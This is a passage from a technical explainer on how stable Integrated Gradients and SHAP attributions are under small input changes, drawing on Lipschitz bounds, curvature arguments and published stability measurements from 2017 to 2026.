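*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proved the single-feature version of the bound, which replaces $L_f$ with that feature's steepest slope and $D$ with the width of its range. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) wrote out the bound for a one-layer model, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $H$ is a smooth function. There $L_f$ is the steepest slope of $H$ times the magnitude of $w$, and $L_g$ is the sharpest curvature of $H$ times the square of that magnitude, so larger weights increase both.

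For the product $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$. It changes exactly as fast as the input, so $L_g = 1$. The distance $D$ is about 3.61, and the gradient's magnitude stays below 3.67 near the input. For the earlier rise in $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1, the bound on the change in IG is about 0.55, while the actual change is 0.21.

For images the bound is even looser, because $D$ overstates the second part. The calculation requires only the greatest distance that any one feature moves. Between a black and a white 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, each value changes by 1, but $D$ is 388. This supports Bhusal and colleagues' view that IG's dependence on the baseline distance is benign, at least when the baseline is far away because many features each move a little.

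### Kinks

The bound assumes that $L_g$ exists, but for many networks it does not. A common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs $\max(0, z)$, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $z = 0$. The opening example can be written as a small ReLU network, since $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$.

Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG may fail to have a finite Lipschitz constant for models with ReLU or maximum functions. It does not always fail, because small input changes affect IG much less when the path crosses a kink than when it runs along one. Take $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with baseline (0, 0). The path to (1, 1) crosses the kink halfway, and IG gives (0.5, 0.5). At (1.01, 1) the crossing comes slightly earlier, and IG gives about (0.508, 0.502). In the opening example, the kink lies on the line $x_1 = x_2$, which passes through the baseline. The path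 to (1, 0.99) runs close beside it, so a tiny change in the input can move the entire path to the other side.

Shifting the kink slightly away from the baseline removes the discontinuity, but a small input change can still move the attributions almost as much. For $\max(x_1, x_2 + 0.001)$, IG is (0.9, 0.099) at (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1).

With an all-zero baseline, the averaging that should make IG steadier than a plain gradient may have no effect. For example, in a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that layers normally add), doubling the input doubles the output. The gradient is then the same at every point between zero and the input, so IG is just the gradient at the input multiplied by the input.

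Smooth models are not safe either if their curves are tight enough. Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right),$$

in which a larger $\beta$ gives a sharper corner. Using it in place of ReLU in the opening example gives a gradient with Lipschitz constant $\beta/2$, so the bound applies. The jump returns anyway as $\beta$ grows:

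| Sharpness $\beta$ | $L_g$ | IG at (1, 0.99) | IG at (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.51 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.51 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.38 and 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.93 and 0.07 | 0.07 and 0.93 |
| ReLU | none | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

### The Hessian, and why many features make things worse

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, traced the problem to second derivatives. The Hessian $H$ of a model is the table of these derivatives: its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope for feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ rises. If the input changes by a small $\delta$, then

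$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

A linear model's gradient is constant because its Hessian is zero, but a curved model's gradient changes when the input moves in at least one direction. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, start from this account and treat the Hessian as a direct measure of how robust gradient attributions are. They exclude attributions taken from a transformer's attention weights, because the robustness of those attributions depends on other factors.

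To show the role of dimension, Ghorbani and colleagues took a single unit, $f(x) = g(w \cdot x)$, with $w$ scaled to magnitude 1. Its gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$, and a small change $\delta$ alters every entry of that gradient by the same proportion:

$$\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}\,(w \cdot \delta)$$

If each feature can change by at most $r$, $w \cdot \delta$ is largest when every feature moves by $r$ in the direction of its weight's sign. It then equals $r$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is $\sqrt d$ for $d$ equal weights. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt d$ is about 388, and changing each value by 0.01 in this way moves the unit's input by almost 4.

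If each feature instead moves up or down by $r$ at random, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and $w \cdot \delta$ is typically about $r$ regardless of the number of features. So for this unit, having more features amplifies changes that line up with the weights but not random noise.

The single-unit example can't show how a ranked list of features changes, because all entries of the gradient change by the same proportion and keep their order. Ghorbani and colleagues divided every map by its total before comparing it with another, and after that division the single unit's map would not change. A small input change can alter the order of the gradient's entries only if the model has at least two units, because then one unit can gain weight while another loses it.

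Their appendix considers a layer of several units whose weight vectors are perpendicular to one another. The gradient is a weighted sum of those vectors and points in the direction that changes the score fastest. The direction that changes the gradient fastest follows the weight vector of only one unit, the one with the largest combination of curvature, output weight and squared magnitude. An input change can therefore alter the map substantially while changing the score less than an equal-sized change along the gradient would. With a single unit, the two directions coincide, so any input change that alters the gradient also alters the prediction.

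Suppose an image has 20,000 pixel values, centred on zero. One unit computes a weighted sum of the left half and another computes a weighted sum of the right half, with every weight equal to 0.01. The model adds the softplus (with $\beta = 1$) of the two sums. At first the left sum is −0.5 and the right sum is 0.5. Raising every value on the left by 0.01 and lowering every value on the right by 0.01 changes each sum by 1, so they become 0.5 and −0.5. The prediction is exactly the same, but the slopes for pixels on the left have risen by about two thirds, and those on the right have fallen to the value the left slopes had before.

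IG changes even more. With an all-zero baseline, the left half's total goes from −0.22 to 0.28, and the right half's from 0.28 to −0.22. SHAP with that baseline produces the same totals because the model is a sum of two separate parts. So this cause of instability affects both methods, whereas kinks affect only IG.

The bound still holds in this case because the input has moved further than it seems. A change of 0.01 in each of 20,000 values has a Euclidean norm of $0.01 \times \sqrt{20{,}000} \approx 1.4$. In high dimensions, pixel changes too small for a person to see can add up to a large change in the distance used in the formula.

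### Curvature at constant output

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made the argument geometrically in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, holding the prediction fixed. All inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. Moving along the surface doesn't change the prediction, but the gradient changes direction where the surface curves.

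On a circle of radius 10, walking a distance of 0.1 turns the perpendicular by about half a degree. On a circle of radius 0.1 the same walk turns it by 57 degrees. Curvature measures this rate of turning, and for a circle it is one divided by the radius. A surface in many dimensions has a separate curvature for each of its principal directions, and the one with the largest absolute value, $\kappa_{\max}$, sets the limit. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at point $p$ rescaled to magnitude 1, and $d_S(p, q)$ the length of the shortest walk from $p$ to $q$ that stays on the surface. For a network with softplus units, Dombrowski and colleagues prove

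$$\lVert n(p) - n(q)\rVert \le \kappa_{\max}\, d_S(p, q) \le \beta\, C\, d_S(p, q)$$

The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights. The proof bounds the Hessian by $\beta$ times a sum of products of the layers' weight magnitudes. It divides this by the smallest gradient magnitude in the neighbourhood to bound the curvature, then adds up the changes in the gradient's direction along the walk. The division matters because the gradient is small where the output is nearly flat, so a small input change can alter its direction a lot.

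A ReLU network in effect has $\beta = \infty$, so the right-hand side is infinite and the surfaces have sharp corners. In the opening example, the inputs with $\max(x_1, x_2) = 1$ form two straight edges that meet in a corner at (1, 1). The gradient turns by 90 degrees between (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), which are 0.02 apart along these edges.

If the surface is folded, two inputs that are close together in a straight line can be far apart along the surface, so the theorem also allows their gradients to be very different even at moderate curvature.

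The bound does not fully explain how IG behaves. Because it is an upper limit, it shows that low curvature guarantees a stable gradient, but not that high curvature necessarily makes the gradient unstable. It also applies to the rescaled gradient at the input, whereas IG averages gradients along the line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.

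The experiments in the same paper partly fill the second gap. Dombrowski and colleagues looked for slight changes to an image that would make its attribution map resemble that of an unrelated image while keeping the network's output nearly constant. In one example, a picture of a dog received the map of a cat. They succeeded with all six explanation methods they tried, including IG, using 100 images per method and the image classifier VGG-16. The predicted class never changed, and the output typically moved by about 0.001. The theorem does not cover IG's averaging, but in these experiments the averaging did not prevent such changes.

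### The 2017 experiments

Ghorbani and colleagues tested how attributions change under deliberate manipulation, which shows what is possible, and under random noise, which a user might meet by accident. They used 512 correctly classified ImageNet images and a compact classifier called SqueezeNet. They compared IG, plain gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes changes in activation back through the network from a reference input. IG used 100 steps and an average image as its baseline.

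The random test moved each pixel value up or down by a fixed amount. When that amount was 8 (pixel values conventionally run from 0 to 255), on average fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods. The predicted classes did not change, and the model's confidence hardly moved.

That figure overstates how different the maps looked. Neighbouring pixels often have similar attributions, so a little noise can replace one with another without moving the bright area of the map. The researchers observed that random noise disturbed only local pockets and left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so the figure doesn't show that the explanation moved to a different object.

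They then searched for the change of the same size that would disrupt the maps most while keeping the predicted class. This moved the maps to other parts of the image and lowered both the overlap and the rank correlation much further than random noise did. IG was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt, probably because it averages gradients along the path from the baseline to the input. A change that sharply alters the gradient at the input may have little effect on the gradients halfway to the baseline.

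Attribution maps for the small images of CIFAR-10 were more robust than those for ImageNet, as the argument from dimension predicts. This is weak evidence at best for that argument, because the CIFAR-10 classifier was also a much simpler network.

### Measurements from 2026

Many newer networks use smooth units instead of ReLU, which might have made IG more stable. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu measured IG on six ImageNet classifiers. ViT-Base, DeiT3, EVA-02 and EfficientNet use smooth units throughout, ResNet101 uses ReLU, and MobileNetV4 mixes the two. The researchers note that $L_f$ and $L_g$ are generally intractable to compute for deep networks, so measurement is the only option here.

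They took 100 images, made 50 random copies of each with every value changed by at most 0.1, and recorded the worst result per image. IG used 200 steps and a black baseline. The comparison included a new method of their own and four existing ones:

- Guided IG bends the path to avoid steep regions.
- Blur IG starts from a blurred image.
- SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.
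- IDGI divides each step's change in output among the features according to their squared gradients.

In each cell below, the first number is max sensitivity, the largest absolute change in the attributions. The second is relative input stability, computed here from the overall magnitudes of the attribution map and the image. A relative input stability of 30 means that the map changes by 30% for each 1% change in the image. For both metrics, lower values mean more stable attributions.

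| Network | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG | SmoothGrad | IDGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.69 / 30 | 0.37 / 88 | 0.18 / 12 | 0.14 / 102 | 0.010 / 19 |
| EfficientNet | 0.35 / 19 | 0.23 / 23 | 0.03 / 6 | 0.05 / 17 | 0.004 / 13 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.90 / 23 | 0.55 / 30 | 0.16 / 10 | 0.11 / 24 | 0.005 / 16 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 / 21 | 0.22 / 20 | 0.07 / 7 | 0.05 / 12 | 0.009 / 16 |
| EVA-02 | 0.66 / 134 | 0.16 / 22 | 0.05 / 12 | 0.04 / 17 | 0.005 / 13 |
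| DeiT3 | 0.64 / 42 | 0.17 / 50 | 0.10 / 10 | 0.04 / 40 | 0.008 / 13 |

IG had the highest max sensitivity of the six methods on every network. On the relative measure, it was the least stable only on EVA-02 and, narrowly, on ViT-Base. Much of the gap in max sensitivity reflects the scale of each method's attribution values. On ResNet101, IG's max sensitivity was 69 times that of IDGI, but its relative score was only 1.6 times as high.

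Results were similar for five more networks, fine-tuned to recognise cat and dog breeds in the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset. IG had the highest max sensitivity on four of them, while Guided IG scored higher than IG on the fifth, DINOv2-S. IG was never the least stable on the relative measure.

These results are compatible with the 2017 finding that IG was the hardest of three methods to disturb. Ghorbani and colleagues divided each attribution map by its total, which removes differences of scale. The 2026 comparison does not include the other two methods they tested, plain gradients and DeepLIFT.

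Smooth units made less difference than the theory might suggest. The two networks with ReLU units had IG's highest max sensitivities, 0.69 and 0.90, but on the relative measure smooth networks had the two highest values as well as the two lowest. A finite $L_g$ can evidently be large enough to have the same effect as a kink, as in the softplus table above. The six networks also differ in size, design and training, so this comparison cannot establish how much the type of unit matters.

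The researchers describe checking that the predicted class stays the same in their worst-case search, but not for the random copies, so some of the attribution changes in the table may be a proper response to a changed prediction. The random copies were also further from the originals than a limit of 0.1 suggests. On ResNet101, dividing max sensitivity by the reported local Lipschitz ratio gives a typical distance of about 22.

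The worst-case search covered only IG, IDGI and the new method, again with changes of at most 0.1 per value. IG's largest absolute change was between 1.8 and 3.7 times as high as under random noise, depending on the network. That is a real increase, but far below the factor of several hundred that the single-unit argument allows. The relative scores of IG and IDGI were close:

| Network | IG, relative score in the worst-case search | IDGI, relative score in the worst-case search |
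|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 117 | 65 |
| EfficientNet | 65 | 78 |
| MobileNetV4 | 41 | 40 |
| ViT-Base | 52 | 58 |
| EVA-02 | 66 | 66 |
| DeiT3 | 78 | 62 |

IG's score of 134 under random noise on EVA-02 is weak evidence that IG is unusually fragile on that model. Its worst-case score there is only 66, though a worst-case score should be at least as high as one under random noise. The worst-case scores are medians over the images. If the random-noise scores are means, a few images with very small attributions could have raised the 134, because the relative measure divides by the size of the attribution map.

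### Whether a changed map is a wrong map

Ghorbani and colleagues distinguish between a fragile network and a fragile explanation method, which many later summaries of their work leave out. A gradient map is meant to show how sensitive the network is to each pixel at one input. If the network is sensitive to different pixels at a neighbouring input, the map there should be different too. In their view, the network is then fragile, and the explanation method is working correctly. Lundstrom and colleagues similarly argue that a more sensitive model ought to have more sensitive IG attributions.

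The reply is convincing for plain gradients, since a gradient is local by definition. It is also reasonable for IG. In the opening example, each attribution correctly describes its own path, because $x_1$ is the only feature that limits the output on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.99), and $x_2$ is the only one on the path to (0.99, 1).

Integrated Gradients (IG) attributions can be correct under the method's own definition and still mislead someone who reads them as shares of credit. At (1, 0.99), an attribution of 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ suggests that the prediction depends entirely on $x_1$. But setting $x_1$ to its baseline value of 0 would lower the output only from 1 to 0.99, because $x_2$ would then determine the output. Similarly, a loan applicant with two nearly equal grounds for approval would learn of only one, and a rounding difference in the data would decide which.

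## Why small input changes move SHAP values

SHAP compares predictions instead of using gradients, so kinks in the model don't make its values jump, but changes in the prediction still move them. By completeness, SHAP values sum to the prediction minus a constant that is the same for every input. If a small change to the input moves the prediction by 0.2, the sum of the attributions must also move by 0.2. With ten features, at least one attribution must move by 0.02 or more.

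*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) uses this argument in reverse. If a model has ten features and no attribution moves by more than 0.02 anywhere in a region around the input, the prediction cannot move by more than 0.2 in that region. So SHAP values can be stable only where the model is stable, and people who receive SHAP values usually get no guarantee that it is.

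Günther and colleagues give the example of a random forest of 100 decision trees that predicts heart disease from age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other measurements. They took one patient and the 50 most similar patients in the data, and computed the marginal SHAP value of age for each. Even among neighbours of the same or nearly the same age, some values were positive and others negative. A doctor who saw only the first patient's value could easily assume that it held for similar patients.

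These neighbours were probably not very close. In another example from the paper, a patient's 50 nearest neighbours covered ages from 29 to 62 and cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl. Some of the spread may therefore reflect real differences between patients. Interactions between features also contribute, because they make the SHAP value for age depend on the patient's other measurements. When the researchers trained an additive model, which is a sum of functions of one feature each, the SHAP value for age depended on age alone.

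Attributions can be unstable even when the prediction is stable, because completeness constrains only their sum, so one can rise while another falls by the same amount. Ruling this out requires a stronger condition on the model.

### From the model's Lipschitz constant to the attributions

Lin and colleagues showed that if a model has a finite Lipschitz constant $L$, the difference between its SHAP values at two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is bounded. Their proof uses $L$ to bound the change in the value function, then uses that bound to limit the change in the SHAP values.

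With a fixed baseline or the marginal distribution, the values that fill in the missing features do not depend on the input. For each set of filled-in values, the two completed inputs differ only in the known features, so the model's outputs differ by at most $L\lVert x - x'\rVert$. Averaging over these sets preserves the bound, so it also applies to the change in each $v(S)$.

A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of the differences $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. If both terms move by at most $L\lVert x - x'\rVert$, their difference moves by at most twice that, and so does the average, because the weights sum to 1. A list of $d$ numbers that are each at most $2L\lVert x - x'\rVert$ has a magnitude of at most $\sqrt d$ times as much. This gives

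$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x')\rVert \le 2\sqrt{d}\;L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The corresponding bound for IG also needs a limit on how fast the gradient changes. This one does not, so it covers ReLU networks.

When $x_1$ rises from 2 to 2.1 in the earlier product example, the SHAP values move by 0.21. The gradient's magnitude is at most 3.67, so the bound is $2\sqrt2 \times 3.67 \times 0.1 \approx 1.04$, about five times the actual change.

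The gap exists partly because the proof lets every $v(S)$ move as far as it can in whichever direction changes each attribution most. No single set of movements can do this for all the attributions at once. When there are few features, a second inequality in the same paper gives a tighter bound. It sums the squared changes over all the teams, and applying it here replaces $2\sqrt d$ with $\sqrt{2^d/d}$. With four features, the factor falls from 4 to 2, but the advantage disappears at eight features.

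The extra factor accounts for possible interactions between features, so it is unnecessary for an additive model. Each attribution then depends only on its own feature, and the whole list of attributions changes by at most $L\lVert x - x'\rVert$. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* uses a single-feature example to prove that a general bound of this type, which multiplies the model's constant by the explanation method's, can hold with equality. Tightening the general bound therefore requires further assumptions, such as additivity.

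### What correlation adds for conditional SHAP

In conditional SHAP, the filled-in values depend on the input. If the feature set $S$ includes an applicant's income but not their debts, a higher income changes the debts that the method fills in. A change to the input then affects $v(S)$ both directly and through the filled-in values.

Lin and colleagues limit the indirect effect with the total variation distance, which is half the area between two probability densities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If no prediction exceeds $B$ in absolute value, switching from one distribution to the other moves the average prediction by at most $2B$ times this distance. They then assume that the distance is at most $M$ times the change in the known features. Under that assumption, $L + 2BM$ replaces $L$:

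$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x')\rVert \le 2\sqrt{d}\,(L + 2BM)\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

For independent features $M = 0$, and the two bounds agree. For features with a joint Gaussian distribution and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, Lin and colleagues derive

$$M = \tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1}) - \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Two standardized features with a positive correlation $\rho$ have the inverse eigenvalues $1/(1-\rho)$ and $1/(1+\rho)$, so $M = \tfrac12\sqrt{2\rho/(1-\rho^2)}$.

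The table applies this to the paper's test case, which has four features, with only the first two correlated. The model is a logistic regression with coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1, which gives $L \approx 1.48$ and $B = 1$. The last column gives the upper limit on how far the attributions can move per unit of change in the input.

| Correlation | $M$ | $L + 2BM$ | Bound on the attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
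| 0 | 0 | 1.48 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 2.63 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 4.56 | 18.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.99 | 11.45 | 45.8 |

For marginal SHAP, the bound is 5.9 regardless of the correlation, so correlation weakens the guarantee only for conditional SHAP. These are worst-case bounds, and $B = 1$ is more pessimistic than necessary. Subtracting 1/2 from every predicted probability leaves the SHAP values unchanged but lowers $B$ to 1/2, which halves the extra term.

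Lin and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 500 samples and explained 50 test inputs. They perturbed each input at 50 magnitudes, up to a distance of 2, with 50 random changes at each magnitude. The attributions never moved further than the bound allows. The largest movements were greater for conditional SHAP than for the other two versions, and they grew with the correlation, as the theory predicts. The size of the bound was a much poorer guide to how far attributions moved. At a correlation of 1, $M$ is infinite and the theorem gives no limit, but the observed changes grew only moderately with the size of the perturbation.

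Lin and colleagues call their bounds overly conservative. They attribute this to using one global constant for all inputs, and they attribute the infinite $M$ to an inequality they used to derive the Gaussian formula. An exact calculation for two features gives $M$ as 0.23, 0.82 and 2.80 at the three nonzero correlations in the table, but $M$ still grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, so the inequality is not the main problem.

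Total variation does not measure how far the filled-in values move. If two features are always equal and the known one goes from 1 to 1.001, so does the filled-in one. The old and new distributions do not overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, although the model's output hardly changes. Tracking how far the values move gives a better bound. For two standardized Gaussian features with correlation $\rho$, changing the known one by $\delta$ shifts the other by $\rho\delta$, so the Lipschitz constant of $v(S)$ is at most $L\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$, which never exceeds $1.42L$.

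With more features, conditional SHAP can still be fragile. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and let $x_3$ be their difference, rescaled to variance 1. Then $x_3 = (x_1 - x_2)/0.14$, so raising $x_1$ by 0.01 moves the filled-in $x_3$ by 0.07. This fragility arises when a missing feature's predicted value changes steeply with the known features. Strong correlation makes that possible but does not always produce it.

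### Why the bound does not cover decision trees

A decision tree has no finite Lipschitz constant, so neither bound applies to it. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is (0, 0). At (0.51, 0.49), adding $x_1$ raises the output from 0 to 1 whether it is added first or second, and adding $x_2$ never changes the output, so the SHAP values are (1, 0). At (0.49, 0.51), the roles are reversed and the SHAP values are (0, 1). The attributions swap even though each feature moves by only 0.02 and the prediction stays at 1.

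The local Lipschitz ratio is 50 here, and it grows without limit as the pair of inputs gets closer to (0.5, 0.5). Sarpong and Commey list continuity, meaning that attributions have no jumps, as a strictly weaker requirement than a finite Lipschitz constant. This tree's SHAP values are not even continuous. In the example with the maximum, only IG flipped, but a tree's output has jumps, so its SHAP values jump too.

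Averaging over background data shrinks the jump but doesn't remove it. If the background values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average prediction is 0.75. Marginal SHAP then gives (0.375, −0.125) at the first input and (−0.125, 0.375) at the second. A feature's attribution changes sign when its value crosses 0.5, because the method uses that value in every team that includes the feature.

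A random forest reduces the jump by averaging many trees with different thresholds. For example, a forest could contain 100 copies of the tree, each with one threshold for both features, and with the thresholds spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. With baseline (0, 0), this forest predicts 0.55 at both inputs, and the SHAP values go from about (0.325, 0.225) to (0.225, 0.325). The ratio falls from 50 to 5. Boosted models instead add up trees that correct one another's errors, so a single tree's jump can carry over to the total at full size.

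### A guarantee for most pairs of inputs

A tree's output is constant except at its thresholds, where it jumps. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, therefore required stability on most pairs of inputs instead of all. Suppose that, for pairs drawn from the data and at most $r$ apart, $|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\lVert x - x'\rVert$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They prove that, if the method replaces missing features with zeros, the SHAP values satisfy the same kind of bound, with $2\sqrt d\,L$ in place of $L$, with probability at least $1-\beta$.

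The failure rate $\beta$ is at least $\alpha$ and can be much larger. SHAP evaluates the model on inputs with some features set to zero, where a model that behaves smoothly on real data can jump. The example tree contradicts Khan and colleagues' statement that $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ when real inputs almost never contain exact zeros. Suppose every real input satisfies $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, with $x_1$ spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The tree predicts 1 for practically all of them, so $\alpha = 0$ however small $L$ is. Yet half of all pairs have $x_1$ values on opposite sides of 0.5, and their SHAP values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If $r$ is large enough to include every pair, $\beta$ is at least one half.

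Conditional SHAP is perfectly stable on the same data. Knowing $x_1$ determines $x_2$, so the expected prediction is 1 whichever features are known, and both features always get 0. The method with the weaker guarantee is therefore not always the less stable one. (Whether 0 and 0 is a good explanation depends on which value function is right.)

Khan and colleagues trained four-layer neural networks with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on the Lipschitz constant. Stronger limits made SHAP attributions more stable. Part of this gain is automatic because the test measured absolute changes in the attributions. Halving a model's output halves its Lipschitz constant and every change in its attributions, but it doesn't affect the ranking of the features or the relative changes.

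They also compared predicted and observed stability for four types of classifier on seven datasets. The observed stability was never below the prediction. The average gap for SHAP ranged from 0.04 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 means that all pairs meet the requirement, so for some models the guarantee was nearly useless for predicting observed stability. The radius $r$ was the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as neighbours. These results therefore concern fairly large input changes.

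### Early measurements

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, first measured the problem for SHAP. On an artificial dataset with two features, SHAP and LIME gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring inputs. This fits the theory, since the linear classifier has no interactions and the same slope everywhere.

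They then trained random forests on standard tabular datasets. For each test input, they searched within a distance of 0.1 for the altered copy with the highest local Lipschitz ratio. SHAP and LIME are slow, so the search could try only 40 copies. In one example from a dataset of Boston house prices, two almost identical inputs got considerably different explanations. Across all their experiments, including some on images, methods that only query the model, such as SHAP and LIME, were more prone to instability than gradient methods.

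The forests make it hard to test SHAP itself because their predictions can jump between nearby inputs. The true ratio of attribution change to input change therefore has no upper limit, and the estimate depends on how large a jump the search happened to find. Sampling noise also raises such estimates, so a high one may come from the forest, the estimator or the attribution method.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. They thought it reasonable for an explanation used in debugging the model to include every influence, even an erratic one, but argued that an explanation used to understand the underlying phenomenon may have to be more stable than the model. SHAP cannot fully provide that stability, because the sum of its attributions must change by as much as the prediction does.

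### Small errors in business data

In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) tested how SHAP values respond to errors that company records might contain, such as a rounded income or an outdated length of employment. They trained a random forest and three boosted-tree models (CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost) on each of three datasets, which covered telecoms customers who cancel, German loan applicants, and employees who resign. For each model, they took 100 test cases, made 20 copies of each with 3% random noise in the numerical features, and compared the SHAP values. The software computes exact SHAP values for trees, so sampling error does not affect the comparison.

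The CIES score is 1 minus the average change in the attributions as a fraction of their original size. Both the change and the original size are weighted by 1/rank, so changes in the leading features matter most. If two attributions go from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.2), the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, the weighted change is 0.067, the weighted original size is 0.333, and the score is 0.8.

The last column below shows the results after the researchers used SMOTE, which adds artificial examples of the rarer outcome to the training data. Only 16% of the employees in that dataset had resigned.

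| Model | Customers | Loans | Employees | Employees, with SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| CatBoost | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LightGBM | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Most explanations changed fairly little under 3% noise. The random forest's were the most stable on two datasets and CatBoost's on the third, roughly as expected if averaging trees reduces the jumps in their output. The forest in the heart disease example looked much less stable, but that example compared different patients rather than slightly altered copies of the same patient.

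An average score doesn't show how much the least stable explanations change. For LightGBM with SMOTE, individual employees' scores ranged from 0 to 0.89, so some explanations changed by as much as their own size. That model predicted 87% of the test cases correctly, about the same as without SMOTE.

Văduva and colleagues also varied the noise on the customer data, using models trained with SMOTE. With no noise, every score is 1. LightGBM's score fell to 0.88 at 1% noise and 0.76 at 10%, so it lost as much in the first percentage point as in the next nine, although they describe the decline as roughly linear. XGBoost followed the same pattern. The early drop may occur because trees often place their thresholds between neighbouring training values, so even tiny errors can move inputs across many of them.

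The noise may have been smaller than the stated 3%. The published procedure scales the features, then adds noise in proportion to each scaled value. If the scaling sets the average to zero, as standard scaling does, a customer with an average income receives almost no noise in that feature. The scores would then be too favourable for typical customers.

The researchers also checked whether explanations were unstable only when predictions were. The rank correlation between explanation stability and prediction stability was 0.72 for random forests but only 0.33 to 0.44 for the boosted models. In many cases, the explanation changed even though the prediction hardly did. This fits the tree example, where credit moves from one feature to the other while the output stays the same.

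Another possible reason is that the attributions and predictions were measured in different units. By default, the SHAP software explains a random forest's probability but a boosted classifier's log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. A rise in log-odds from 4 to 5 moves the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993. If the researchers kept the default, a boosted model's attributions could change by a total of 1 while the probability they used to measure prediction stability barely moved. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that the explanations changed independently of the model's output.

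### Marginal and conditional SHAP on patient records

*DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) compares the stability of a marginal and a conditional version of SHAP. Its models predict a patient's survival, or the time until a disease develops, from records of repeated visits. Each measurement in each time period counts as a separate feature, so many features are strongly related. The marginal version fills in missing measurements from other patients' records. The conditional version predicts them from the previous period with linear regressions and adds Gaussian noise.

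The researchers added Gaussian noise to the inputs and measured relative input stability, where lower is better. On simulated patients and on data from 312 people with a liver disease, the median logarithm of this measure was about three times as high for the conditional version. On a multiple sclerosis dataset, the two versions were about equally unstable.

The first two results agree in direction with the theory of Lin and colleagues, since conditional SHAP lets a change in one measurement alter the others. Anokhina and colleagues instead suggest that the regressions' estimated coefficients add variance. This would be convincing if they fitted new regressions for every altered input, but their software's design implies that they fitted them only once. In that case, the same coefficients apply before and after the change, so errors in them can distort the attributions but do not add new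 randomness.

Those errors can still make the method too sensitive. In a separate check, the researchers explained a linear model of independent features, whose exact SHAP values are known. The marginal version reproduced them almost perfectly, while the conditional version had a typical error of 0.05. They suspect the regressions found relationships that did not exist. If so, changing one measurement would wrongly shift the filled-in values of others, which would change the attributions.

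Random sampling is another possible cause. The conditional version of SHAP draws its filled-in values at random, so new draws for the altered input would change the attributions even if nothing else did. Relative input stability, like other worst-case ratios, magnifies this noise.

The method also only roughly approximates conditional SHAP. It predicts each period from the one before, so it does not use a known later measurement to estimate a missing earlier one, and it draws the first period's values without regard to the known features. The researchers could separate these explanations with the simulated data, because they know its true distribution and already used it to compute reference SHAP values. Repeating the noise test with that distribution and a fixed set of random draws would show how much instability remains without fitting errors or sampling noise.

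Lower stability did not always mean lower accuracy. On the simulated data, the conditional version had half the marginal version's error against the reference values for one survival model (0.0032 compared with 0.0064), but about twice its error for the other (0.0273 compared with 0.0135). The reference values were conditional SHAP values, which favours the conditional version.

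## How correlated features change SHAP values

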